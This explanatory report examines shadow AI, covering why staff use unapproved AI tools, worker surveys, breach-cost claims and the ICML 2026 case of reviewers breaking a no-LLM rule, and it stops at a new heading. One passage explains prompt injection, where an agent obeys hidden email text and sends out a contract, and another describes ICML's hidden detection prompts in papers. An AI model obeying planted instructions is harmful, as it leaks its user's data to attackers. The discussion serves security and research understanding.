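# Why organizations adopt risky AI tools against their own security guidance

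## What it means to adopt AI against one's own guidance

Most organizations that handle sensitive information have rules about the software their staff may use. Many now also list permitted AI tools, warn staff what not to paste into a chatbot, or, in some places, ban AI outright. Staff often use AI against these rules, and sometimes the people responsible for the rules do too. Between December 2025 and April 2026, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 executives, managers and other leaders at 27 operators of energy, water and communications networks about how their organizations deal with AI. One of the 32 acknowledged having used an AI tool outside the organization's controls to prepare a technical report. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports that interviewees at 26 of the 27 organizations described such use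 as common. The remaining organization had blocked unapproved tools early on.

Security guidance means an organization's written rules, warnings or review findings on which tools its people may use and with what data. An approved tool is an AI tool that the organization has reviewed and allowed for stated uses. Among the Australian operators, it was most often Microsoft Copilot. Shadow IT is hardware, software or services that people use for work without the IT department's approval. Shadow AI is shadow IT that involves AI tools, such as a personal ChatGPT account used for work at a company that has paid for Copilot.

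An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with the user's permissions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) divides an agent into three parts: a connection to a language model, a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and tools to act with, such as a command line, a file system or a web browser. By that definition, a commercial coding assistant is an agent, and so is a script of a few dozen lines that an employee wrote one afternoon. The script has no installer, so it does not appear in inventories of installed software.

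The term "shadow IT" predates these AI tools, and researchers have never quite agreed on its definition. Silic and Back (2014), in *Shadow IT*, included anything employees use without formal approval. The *Shadow IT* guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre instead focuses on whether the organization knows about the technology, and refers to "unknown assets". A messaging app that everyone in the IT department knows about but nobody approved is shadow IT under the first definition and a doubtful case under the second. Neither definition covers a tool that the head of the organization approved against the advice of the security staff, because that tool is both known and approved. It may still be exactly what the guidance warned about.

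### Four situations that look alike

Talk of people "ignoring the AI policy" runs together situations that have little in common beyond the tool.

In the simplest case, staff break a clear rule. All the Australian operators blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, on government advice, and a few banned every public AI service once they had an approved one to offer. Under such a ban, an employee who photographs a screen with a phone and gives the picture to a public chatbot, a workaround one interviewee mentioned, is breaking the rule.

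Often, though, an organization has no rule, or nobody can say what its rule covers. One interviewee told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that employees used approved technology, with data they were authorized to see, in ways no one had assessed. Others said vendors had turned on AI features in software the organization already owned. Some rules came only after the habit had formed. Employees may also be unaware of a rule that applies to them. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) cites one study in which 80 percent of the employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so, and another in which four of nine organizations had no policy that would cover shadow IT.

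An exception is formal permission for a named person or group to do what the rule forbids to others. One Australian interviewee described a process of this kind, in which people formally accept the risk. People who use an exception are not disobeying the rule, but the reasons for the rule still apply, since the outside provider receives the same confidential file whether a director or a trainee sends it. An exception is easily confused with the ability to get around the rule. Several interviewees mentioned system administrators who have that ability and install whatever they like without asking permission.

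An override happens when those in charge approve a tool despite a negative finding by their own reviewers. Everyone who uses the tool is then following the rules, so research on unapproved use excludes these cases.

The four cases differ in whether the user faced a clear rule or finding and, if so, who decided to go against it. If there was no clear rule or finding, the guidance has a gap. If users decided for themselves, they broke a rule. If someone with the authority to do so exempted one person or group, it was an exception. If the leadership went ahead for the whole organization, it was an override.

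Real cases can move from one category to another. An Australian interviewee said of the public tools that staff were using, "we'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version." The organization tolerates the practice until the block, after which an employee doing the same thing is in breach. Executives who promote AI and encourage experiments blur the categories further, because staff take their enthusiasm for permission. The distinctions still matter, because training can help an employee who never heard of the rule but not a minister who read the warning and signed anyway. They also matter for measurement, since surveys about "unapproved tools" will tend to mix rule-breaking with gaps in the rules and miss exceptions and overrides entirely.

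### What the guidance is for

The oldest worry is about data. When an employee pastes a document into a consumer AI service, a copy goes to a company that may have no contract with the employer. According to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, which reports on an NCSC briefing of September 2026, the provider may store the material or use it to improve the service unless specific privacy controls are in place. In the Australian interviews, the material sent out included engineering drawings, spreadsheets, regulatory submissions, and in one case program code that contained personal information, which made it a privacy breach. One organization's software for detecting outgoing sensitive data raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, though many of these may have been harmless. The quality of the AI model has little to do with these risks. One interviewee's answer to staff who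 preferred ChatGPT or Claude was that they could turn on some of the same models inside Copilot. Using the approved tool adds an agreement about the data and a log of what happened to it.

The log matters because infrastructure operators in Australia must by law report cyber incidents and manage their risks in a way that regulators can check, and because after an accident someone has to reconstruct who did what and on the basis of which information. If a chatbot drafted part of a safety document and no record of that exists, investigators can't trace where that part came from. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call the gradual buildup of such gaps "assurance erosion", in which the organization looks compliant but lacks the evidence to prove it. Their interviewees had seen no catastrophe and mostly described the incidents as minor, which is some comfort. But these were senior people describing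 what they could see, and throughout the interviews they complained that they could not see much, especially once staff moved to their own phones.

Agents introduce different kinds of danger. The best known is prompt injection, in which an AI system reads text hidden in a document, message or web page and wrongly treats it as an instruction. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no dependable way to tell them apart. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarize the week's email, and one message includes a line, in white letters on a white background, asking the agent to send the latest contract to an outside address. The employee never sees the line, but the model reads it, and if the agent follows the instruction, it sends the contract. Canale and Soulis point to benchmark tests in which agents followed planted instructions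 like this in a substantial share of cases.

A chatbot that is tricked mostly produces a bad answer, but the damage an agent can do depends on what it can access, which is usually everything its user can access. The documentation for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a warning that a tool server on a person's computer runs with that person's account permissions. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore use the employee's files, logins and services without stealing a password. This is why security teams reacted so strongly to OpenClaw, an agent that employees kept installing in 2026 after their companies had banned it.

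Agents are also hard to find. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers and tested it five times on a single workstation, against 12 artificial agents and a set of harmless programs. Two simple rules based only on behavior (a program connects to a remote service and also runs commands) flagged every "behavioural twin", a program identical to an agent except that the service it connects to has no AI. The detector itself checks which service a program connects to. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs, but it caught an agent that connected only now and then in about one scan in three. The test is far too small to show how well any product would work in a real company, but it is a reason to be careful with one result from Australia, where interviewees reported no shadow agents. They may well have been right, but not having seen any agents is weak evidence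 that there were none.

Canale and Soulis argue in the same paper that agents will make shadow IT grow faster, because agents write unapproved scripts and automations that stay on the machine, and some of these are agents too. In their model, the growth becomes exponential once these programs multiply faster than the organization removes them. They acknowledge that the model is based on assumptions rather than measurements.

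### Shadow IT before generative AI

Little of the human behavior behind this is new. Silic and Back examined a database of shadow software and found that the most used kinds were content apps, utility tools and "greynet" programs, which are instant messengers and similar network applications that staff install themselves. By 2018 the literature was large enough for Klotz and colleagues to review 107 studies of shadow IT and related topics, all published since 2000.

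The two most common causes in their tally, each found in 41 percent of the studies, are official systems that do the job badly and an IT department that does not understand what the rest of the business needs. The wish to perform better, together with the example of colleagues, appears in 30 percent, slow IT departments in 21 percent, and a lack of restrictions in only 12 percent. Most of the studies are based on interviews and case studies, and the percentages measure how many mention each cause, not how often it occurs.

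Bad official tools, the most popular explanation for why people use unofficial ones, may not fully account for the practice. In a study cited by Klotz and colleagues, Haag and others found that users and non-users of shadow systems thought the official system equally useful. They concluded that improving the official system would probably not stop people from using shadow systems. A good approved chatbot may therefore reduce shadow AI by less than its buyers hope, and several of the Australian operators did find that staff kept using their public tools after Copilot arrived.

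The sources mostly agree on motives. *Shadow IT* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2017) says that most users may mean well toward their employer, though some do not. The NCSC's *Spotlight on shadow IT* says more firmly that malice is rare and that staff are usually struggling to finish a task with the tools they have. People who mean well can still judge the danger differently from the people who wrote the rule. In one study in the review, all ten IT managers mentioned security threats from cloud services, but only four of the ten business managers were concerned about them.

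Haag and Eckhardt also predicted that strict blocking would backfire, and left the prediction for others to test. Someone who adopted a forbidden tool because the official one was in the way would face a bigger obstacle and respond by hiding the tool better. Official advice has since come close to this view. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the agency tells organizations to try to reduce shadow AI but not to expect to eliminate it.

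Canale and Soulis draw on a study of what happened to 27 shadow systems, at companies based in Germany and Switzerland, after the organization discovered them. Twelve carried on officially, four under the IT department and eight under the business units that had created them. Eleven were replaced, and four disappeared without a successor. At one mid-sized bank, the IT department took over a unit's system for distributing market data because it worked well and many people depended on it. The systems that disappeared tended to have technical and human problems at once, such as an outdated platform and a supplier that had gone bankrupt. Since the researchers could only study systems that people were willing to discuss, failures and embarrassments are probably underrepresented. Even so, employees who expected their unofficial tool to become official one day had some reason to.

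The best-known finding of the period is that chief information officers, the executives who run IT departments, vastly underestimate how much shadow IT they have. Klotz and colleagues repeat it in their introduction, and Haag and Eckhardt put the true extent at ten times what the officers suspect. Both papers rely on the same 2015 press article for these claims, not on their own research. An article published that August under the same headline, TechCentral.ie's *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015), attributes the finding to Cisco, the network equipment maker.

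Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma* reports that IT departments at large corporate customers guessed their companies used 51 cloud services on average, while traffic on their networks showed 730. The gap is so wide that small errors are unlikely to reverse it. But Cisco was selling an assessment of cloud use in the same post, and its count gives a service that one employee tried once the same weight as a service that a whole department relies on. About six months later, Cisco reported an estimate of 91 against a true average of about 1,120. CIO Dive, which covered the update, also quoted Forrester analyst Andras Cser, whose own estimates of shadow IT were closer to 30 or 40 percent. A percentage is hard to compare with a count of services, but his figure plainly describes a smaller problem than Cisco's. Many analysts still agreed with Cisco that few IT departments had a good idea of how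 much shadow IT they had.

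## How many people use AI tools their employer has not approved

Cisco measured shadow IT by counting the cloud services in its customers' network traffic, but researchers who study shadow AI have mostly surveyed workers. Six surveys published in 2025 and 2026 asked people whether they use AI at work without approval or against the rules, and the headline results range from 27 to 71 percent.

The largest of the six is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The university and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, paid for it. About two-thirds of the respondents had jobs. Of those who used AI at work, 44 percent said they had at some point "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines", 48 percent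 had uploaded company information to a public AI tool, and 61 percent had avoided revealing that they used AI. The question about policies does not mention unapproved tools. It can include employees who broke a policy while using an approved tool, for example by giving customer records to the company's own chatbot, and it misses those who used a personal ChatGPT account at a company with no policy.

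Five companies ran or paid for the other surveys, and all of them sell something that an employer worried about shadow AI might buy. *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* comes from Microsoft, which sells Copilot. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) presents a survey for PagerDuty, whose software helps companies handle IT failures. IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) covers BlackFog's survey, and BlackFog sells products that stop data from leaving a company. 1Password, which published *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025), sells password managers and access controls. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports figures from Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, accountants and public agencies.

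| Survey | When and whom | What respondents said they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | October 2025; 2,003 UK employees | Used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |
| PagerDuty, in Janke | April 2026; 1,250 office staff outside IT, at companies with revenue of $500 million or more in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US | Used AI at work while believing that company policy did not permit it | 66% |
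| BlackFog, in IT Brief | Published January 2026; 2,000 employees of UK and US companies with more than 500 staff | Use AI tools their employer has not approved | 49% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025; workers in 47 countries who use AI | Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 44% |
| Thomson Reuters, in Butler | Published 2026; professionals across industries | Use AI tools their organization has not sanctioned | 34% (government: 27%) |
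| 1Password | Published October 2025; 5,200 desk workers in six countries | Used AI tools their company had not approved | 27% |

The two surveys that look most alike differ the most in their results. Microsoft and 1Password both published surveys in October 2025 that covered British workers. Microsoft found that 71 percent of them had used unapproved AI, while 1Password found that 28 percent had. Since both figures are for Britain, differences between countries can't explain the gap. Microsoft's figure covers "unapproved consumer AI tools" and 1Password's covers "unapproved AI tools", which should if anything make Microsoft's figure lower. 1Password surveyed only desk workers, who probably use more AI than the average employee, so its figure should be higher. The remaining possible explanations are the exact wording of the questions, how each firm found its respondents, and what came before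 the question in the survey. Microsoft's announcement gives the result but not the question. Workplace Insight's *Most people now use unapproved AI tools despite security and privacy risks* describes the 71 percent as workers who "have used or tried" such tools, which may be a clue to the wording.

### What the questions count

If a company has never considered which AI tools to allow, any AI tool its employees use is unapproved. In Microsoft's survey, 28 percent gave the lack of a work-approved option as a reason for using consumer tools. A survey for IDA, a Danish professional association, found that 39 percent of people who had used an AI assistant at work had received no guidelines from their employer, and another 13 percent found the guidelines unclear, so more than half of these users could not have said with confidence whether they were breaking a rule.

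Respondents also have to judge borderline cases themselves. In BlackFog's survey, 34 percent used the free version of a tool whose paid version their company had approved, and presumably only some of them counted that as approved use. In the Melbourne study, 33 percent of AI users whose employers had no policy on generative AI still reported behavior that the study classes as "contravening policies". This is partly because the category includes uploading sensitive material, which older confidentiality rules may well forbid. But the result also suggests that people answer such questions according to what feels improper, without checking which rule applies.

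PagerDuty's question comes closest to measuring rule-breaking because PagerDuty asked what users believed at the time, though those beliefs may have been wrong. In 2024, 1Password used narrower wording and reported that 22 percent of employees admitted to "knowingly violating company rules" on generative AI, a third of PagerDuty's figure. The wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the surveys were about two years apart and AI use grew a great deal in between.

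News reports tend to describe these results in stronger terms. Euronews (2025) first said Microsoft's result was about tools that people's employers had not approved, then a few lines later wrote of "unauthorised AI systems". The web address of *Intentionally hide using AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes PagerDuty's 66 percent as office workers who "admit to secretly using banned AI tools". PagerDuty asked about secrecy in a separate question, and 39 percent said they would rather use AI without telling anyone.

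Frequency matters almost as much as the definition. Microsoft's 71 percent covers anyone who has ever used an unapproved tool, even once, while 51 percent used one every week. The weekly figure is more useful to a security team, because weekly users send out far more data than people who tried a tool once.

### One workforce, two percentages

In the Melbourne study, 44 percent of workers who intentionally use AI at work have contravened a policy at least once, but that is only about 32 percent of all workers in the sample. The survey found that 27 percent never intentionally use AI at work, and it did not ask them about misuse. Out of 1,000 typical workers, that leaves 730 who use AI, of whom about 321 have contravened a policy.

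The 44 percent also includes 13 percent who chose "rarely". Excluding them leaves 31 percent of the 730, or about 226 people, which is 23 percent of all workers. So "44 percent have broken AI policy" and "23 percent break AI policy at least sometimes" both describe the same workers' answers, though the first figure would fall in the middle of the table above and the second would be the lowest in it.

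The larger number is the one that other publications repeat. KPMG's sales brochure *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), which ends with a page of governance services the firm offers, gives 44 percent as a share "of employees" without mentioning that the question went only to people who use AI. Canale and Soulis, whose interest is academic rather than commercial, also wrote "44% of employees", and the Melbourne study's own summary is equally imprecise about who was asked. PagerDuty's post describes its 66 percent as a share of "office professionals" and later as a share of "workers who have used AI". Both can be right only if practically everyone in the sample has used AI.

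The choice of base also affects comparisons between groups. Thomson Reuters found less unapproved use among government professionals (27 percent) than among professionals in general (34 percent), but this may be simply because fewer government staff use AI. Government was among the sectors with the lowest AI use in the Melbourne study, and after accounting for how often people used AI, Gillespie and colleagues found no difference between industries in careless or improper use.

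### How much the sponsors matter

A company that sells controls has a reason to ask a broad question and lead with the highest figure. Microsoft's announcement claims that "only enterprise-grade AI delivers the functionality that employees want". Its 71 percent figure could still be accurate, and the sponsor's interest is a poor guide to the size of the result, since 1Password also sells controls and has the lowest figure in the table, 27 percent. However, 1Password's own page leads with a higher number, the 37 percent who follow their company's AI policy only "most of the time", while the 27 percent appears in coverage such as Help Net Security's *Employees keep finding new ways around company access controls*.

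PagerDuty's result on disciplinary action is more doubtful than its headline result. Among employees who had used AI outside company policy, 48 percent said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. If these are the same two-thirds of office staff who used AI against what they believed were the rules, then nearly a third of all office staff at large companies in four countries have faced formal consequences over AI, which is very hard to believe. The follow-up question may have gone to a smaller group, or people on a survey panel may tick such boxes rather freely. If they do, the 66 percent is less reliable too.

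Estimates can also be too low. Gillespie and colleagues warn that theirs may be, because people tend to give answers that make them look good, even in an anonymous survey. One of the Australian infrastructure managers interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues thought that "close to 80 or 90%" of people used shadow AI. The researchers had nothing to sell, but this figure is one manager's guess, since they chose interviewees for their knowledge of governance and did not try to estimate how common the practice is.

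Vendor figures have also entered official advice. When the NCSC warned about shadow AI in September 2026, it cited Microsoft's 71 percent and said this suggested the practice was widespread, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Every figure in the table would support that modest conclusion, but not all of them would support a stronger one, such as that most British employees defy their employers.

### Evidence from Denmark

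The best independent evidence comes from a survey by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, economists who study how AI chatbots affect wages and jobs. In late 2024, they and Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations to take it, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 responded, from 7,000 workplaces. The researchers drew names from official registers and sent the invitations to the digital mailbox that every Dane has, which is a much better way to find respondents than a commercial panel. They chose occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, so the results will overstate use in the workforce as a whole.

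*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that about 40 percent of workers whose employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided tools or training had used chatbots on the job, but only about 7 percent used them daily. Where the employer encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93 percent had used one and 28 percent did so daily. The 40 percent is probably the nearest thing to a neutral estimate of how many people in such jobs take up AI without their employer's encouragement. It doesn't measure disobedience, since most of these employers may have said nothing about chatbot use.

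Outright bans were rare. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, RFBerlin's summary of the study, reports that 43 percent of the workers had an employer who encouraged chatbots, 21 percent had one who allowed them, and 6 percent had one who prohibited them. Even if every worker under a ban had ignored it, only 6 percent of the sample would have been breaking one. Employers in Britain or the United States may be stricter, and a company that allows one chatbot can forbid the rest. Still, results like 49 or 71 percent probably don't consist mainly of people breaking bans.

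The jump from 40 to 93 percent may not be entirely the effect of encouragement, because influence can run in both directions. A firm with many enthusiasts is more likely to buy a company chatbot, and a firm that buys one may attract more enthusiasts. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, said that employers' investments "boost adoption". The 2026 version is right to be more careful, and mostly says that encouragement and use go together.

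Rules do seem to hold some people back. In the first round of the survey, a year earlier, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) found in *The Adoption of ChatGPT* that workers saw a lot of potential in the tool, but employers' restrictions and a need for training often hindered its use. The researchers also told workers what experts thought ChatGPT could do for their occupation. This changed workers' beliefs but had little effect on whether they used it, as one would expect if something other than their opinion of the tool was holding them back.

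The Melbourne study seems to point the opposite way, but its figures on bans cover only people who use AI, so they leave out everyone who obeyed a ban by not using it. Among AI users whose employers had banned generative AI, 67 percent reported breaking policies or similar behavior, compared with 56 percent where a policy guided its use and 33 percent where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues take this as a sign that bans may be ineffective. However, if a company of 100 people bans AI and 90 of them stop using it, a survey of its AI users will reach only the other ten and find that nearly all of them break the rule, although the ban worked on 90 percent of the staff. (The real figure may be 67 percent and not close to 100 because the survey counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI.) The same study has some evidence of people who obeyed. Of the 27 percent of workers who never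 used AI, 14 percent gave as a reason that AI tools were not approved or allowed, which comes to just under 4 percent of all workers.

### What shadow AI costs when there is a breach

Employee surveys measure how many people use unapproved AI tools, but not how often this causes harm. The most cited figures on harm come from a yearly study of data breaches that IBM publishes with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The latest edition, released in July 2026, covers 602 organizations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, up 12 percent in a year. Shadow AI played a part in 43 percent of security incidents, more than twice the previous year's share, and the average cost of those breaches also rose, according to Cybersecurity Dive. More than two-thirds of the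 organizations had no process for limiting shadow AI.

Another figure from the same edition is easy to confuse with these. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) refers to attackers' use of AI, mostly for deepfakes and malicious software, not to employees' use of AI tools.

The claim that shadow AI makes breaches more expensive goes back to the previous year, when IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* became the first edition to examine shadow AI. In presenting the report, IBM wrote that a high level of shadow AI "added an extra USD 670,000" to the average cost of a breach. "Added" implies that shadow AI caused the difference, which a comparison of averages cannot show.

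Such a difference can arise even if shadow AI adds nothing to the cost of a breach. Suppose half of the breached organizations are large and half are small, and a breach costs $6 million at a large one and $4 million at a small one, whatever AI tools the staff use. Suppose two-thirds of the large organizations have a lot of shadow AI, but only one-third of the small ones do. The organizations with a lot of shadow AI are then mostly large, and their breaches cost $5.33 million on average. The others are mostly small, and their breaches average $4.67 million. The difference is about $670,000, all of it due to size. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. In PagerDuty's survey, the share who used AI against what they took to be company policy rose to 72 percent at organizations with 1,500 or more employees. Weak security in general would have the same effect as size, since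 a company that cannot keep track of its staff's AI tools may also be slow to notice an intruder.

The high cost of a breach could also make investigators more likely to find shadow AI, because expensive breaches usually get longer investigations, which turn up more unapproved tools. Better detection may also explain part of the jump to 43 percent, since by 2026 investigators knew to look for shadow AI. Use grew as well, and the figures don't show how much of the jump came from each.

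IBM's sample also contains only organizations that had a breach, so it can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. That would require a comparison with similar organizations that had none. Shadow AI has very likely cost some organizations money, but nobody has yet measured how much.

### What people say about their reasons

Several of the surveys asked why people use unapproved tools, and the answers are mostly mundane. In Microsoft's survey, 41 percent said they were used to the tools from their personal life. BlackFog found that 60 percent thought unapproved tools were worth the security risk if they helped them work faster or meet a deadline, and 63 percent thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option. People who have an approved tool may dislike it, but that depends on the product and the company. Butler blames slow government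 procurement, which is plausible and fits the older research on shadow IT, but her figures only show how many people use unapproved tools, not why.

Answers like these fit the view that malice is rare, but they are weak evidence of people's motives. Respondents choose from a list that the sponsor wrote, and "it helps me work faster" is more comfortable to tick than "I didn't think the rule applied to me". Respondents can also agree that a risk is worth taking without having weighed it. Only 32 percent of Microsoft's respondents said they were concerned about the privacy of the data they put into consumer tools, so many may not have seen a risk at all.

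Ignorance of the rules explains a good part of the behavior. In the Melbourne study, 56 percent of AI users had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed, more than the 44 percent who admitted to breaking a policy. Ignorance of AI does not seem to be the problem, because employees with AI training were more likely to report careless or improper use than those without (63 against 46 percent), and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often each group used AI. They suggest that trained users may have formed their habits before the rules arrived, or may feel that their knowledge entitles them to decide for themselves. Both explanations are reasonable, but the survey cannot show which is right because it questioned each person once and did not ask whether the habits or the rules came first.

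Pressure may matter too. Nearly half of the employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI, and people under more strain at work reported more careless use. The correlation was 0.31, so strain is associated with about a tenth of the variation in careless use. Strain might make people careless with AI, or impossible deadlines might cause both.

Researchers using this kind of survey cannot check answers against what people did, or establish that people knew the rule at the time. To do both, they need a setting in which everyone has explicitly agreed to the rule and someone can detect violations without asking.

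## Reviewers who agreed not to use AI and used it

In early 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) checked whether its reviewers were following the rules they had agreed to on using language models. ICML is one of the largest conferences in AI research and received 24,661 papers that year. Before a paper is accepted, several other researchers read it, score it and write a review. Many researchers now use a language model for some of this work, which is why the organizers made the rules. They caught 506 people who had used a model after agreeing not to.

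### Two policies and a choice

ICML 2025 had banned any use of language models in reviewing. In November 2025 the organizers asked past reviewers what policy they wanted. Only 74 people answered, of whom about 40 percent strongly preferred a ban and about 30 percent strongly preferred to be allowed some use. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) argued that any single policy would alienate a large part of the field, so they announced two policies.

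The conservative policy barred reviewers from using a language model at any stage, except by accident in tools such as web search or a spelling checker. The permissive policy let them use one to understand the paper, find related work and polish text they had written, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

Authors could insist on the ban for their own papers, and did so for 29 percent of the papers in the main track. If they also served as reviewers, they had to be willing to work under the ban themselves. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which several of the organizers co-wrote, reports that 2,726 reviewers preferred the ban, 5,711 preferred the permissive policy, and 8,387 were fine with either. The rules that ICML published beforehand allowed the organizers to put reviewers who wanted the permissive policy under the ban if they ran short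 of reviewers, but they never had to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) stresses that no reviewer who strongly preferred to use AI ended up under the ban.

Many reviewers, though, agreed to the ban without much enthusiasm. The figures in Kim and colleagues imply that about seven in ten main-track reviewers under the ban had said they would accept either policy. Some may have said so only because they wanted human reviews for their own papers. Another 486 people joined late, when the conference needed more reviewers, and the organizers put them under the ban without asking which policy they preferred.

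These reviewers were less likely than most employees to have broken the rule out of ignorance. They saw their policy on the conference website and on every paper they had to review. ICML asked them to affirm on the review form that they had followed it and understood that a violation could lead to the rejection of their own papers. Anyone who broke the ban therefore signed a false statement, although people do tick such boxes without reading them. Two months after the reviewing, about 10 percent of reviewers surveyed were unsure which policy they had been under.

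### How the organizers checked

The organizers used a harmless form of prompt injection. In the file of each paper, they hid an instruction for any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew different phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who wrote the review alone would have practically no chance of using both phrases, and someone inspected every match by hand in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and mentioned it. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one false accusation, across all the reviews under the ban, at 1 in 10,000.

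The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, and the organizers deleted those reviews. Fifty-one of the reviewers had used AI in more than half of their reviews, so the organizers removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews.

Each paper submitted to ICML must have one author nominated to review other people's work, and 398 of the 506 reviewers were serving in that role. As a heavier penalty, the organizers rejected the 497 papers these 398 represented, about 2 percent of all submissions. They did so regardless of the papers' quality and even when the co-authors had followed the rules.

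### What the 1 percent leaves out

Agarwal and colleagues correctly described the 795 reviews as about 1 percent of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI and so could not break the ban. Kim and colleagues later reported that roughly 53,000 reviews were written under the ban, and the 795 are about 1.5 percent of those.

The rate is higher still when measured per reviewer instead of per review. About 63 percent of the conference's 17,886 reviewers, or some 11,300, were under the ban, and 506 of them (4.5 percent) had at least one review flagged. The two rates differ because a typical reviewer wrote nearly five reviews.

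The 4.5 percent figure is a lower bound. When the organizers tested the hidden instructions on leading models shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed them more than 80 percent of the time, but not always. The ban also covered many uses that leave no trace in a review's text, such as asking a chatbot to explain a theorem. Agarwal and colleagues thought the check might catch only "the most egregious and careless uses".

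The organizers ran the same check on roughly 34,000 reviews written under the permissive policy, without punishing anyone, and it flagged 2.9 percent. Of the permissive-policy reviewers who answered the later survey, 91.5 percent said they had used a language model. Much of that use was the permitted kind, which would rarely carry the phrases into a review, so the check can flag few reviews even when AI use is common.

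Of the 732 reviewers under the ban who answered the anonymous survey, 165 (22.5 percent) said they had used a language model anyway. The organizers had excluded reviewers they had already caught, so these violators are in addition to the 506. Only about 7 percent of all reviewers took part. Winners of reviewing awards were overrepresented, but correcting for this hardly changes the result. Rule-breakers may still have been less willing to answer, or to answer truthfully.

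A third estimate is higher still. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that classifies text as written by a person, by AI or by both. For papers under the ban, it classified only 52 percent of the reviews as human-written. Such programs make mistakes, so this result does not prove that AI was used in the other 48 percent.

Comparing AI use between two groups is safer than relying on the measured level in either one, since false alarms should affect both about equally. The organizers had randomly assigned 1,920 of the reviewers who would accept either policy, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. Pangram classified 48 percent of the sampled reviews from the ban group as human-written, against 35 percent from the permissive group. Because the assignment was random, the 13-percentage-point difference is good evidence that the ban reduced AI use.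 None of the workplace surveys can provide such evidence about a company's policy, because employers don't assign policies at random.

### A heavy penalty and a known check

The usual theory of why people obey rules like this one is deterrence. In its simplest form, a rule holds when

*p* × *S* > *B*

where *p* is the chance of being caught as the person sees it, *S* is the cost of the penalty to that person, and *B* is the benefit of breaking the rule. An organization can make a rule hold better by catching more people, punishing them harder, or making the forbidden thing less useful, for instance by offering a good alternative.

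It seems the condition should have held easily at ICML. Using AI saved reviewers some time on unpaid work, but ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warned that those who broke the AI policy could lose every submission on which they were an author. For a doctoral student, one rejected paper can mean months of delay.

A rough calculation makes the penalty look smaller. If the survey is right that 22.5 percent of the reviewers who were not caught had also used AI, there were about 2,400 violators in addition to the 506, and the organizers caught roughly one in six. The conference accepted 27 percent of papers, so most of the papers rejected as a penalty would probably have been rejected anyway. One-sixth of 27 percent is 4.5 percent, so a violator with one average paper had about a 1 in 22 chance of losing an acceptance because of the penalty.

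If an acceptance is worth 100 hours of work to the reviewer (an invented figure), the expected penalty is four and a half hours. Someone with five reviews to write could reasonably hope to save more than that with a chatbot, and 76 percent of the reviewers who used one said it saved them time. The calculation leaves out the embarrassment and the conversation with one's co-authors, which may be the worst part of the penalty. It also assumes the same risk for all violators, although the careless ones ran a much higher risk.

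The condition depends on the reviewer's own estimate of the chance of being caught, which makes this case puzzling. The check was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, from February 12 to March 12. On February 14, ICML added a note to its instructions saying that it would not penalize papers for containing prompts that merely seek to detect AI use by reviewers. Yet 506 people used AI carelessly, although anyone who had followed the news would have put the chance of being caught for this quite high.

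Most of the reviewers who were caught had probably not heard of the check. Public information does not reach every one of 11,300 busy people, and someone who is late with a review may not think about enforcement. If so, the condition still holds, but a penalty deters only people who have it in mind when they are tempted. Others may have known of the check and thought their own use too minor to count. The survey can't settle this, because it excluded the people who had been caught.

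The 108 flagged reviewers who did not represent a paper under review faced a much lighter penalty than those who did. Deterrence theory predicts that reviewers in their position would break the ban more often, but checking this requires the total number of such reviewers under the ban, which the published figures do not include.

Most reviewers said they obeyed, and deterrence doesn't fully explain that either. Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 62 percent mentioned the policy. Others said they distrusted the models or wanted to form their own judgment. Breaking the rule would benefit people like these very little or leave them worse off, so they would have complied with a small penalty or none.

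### How people excuse themselves

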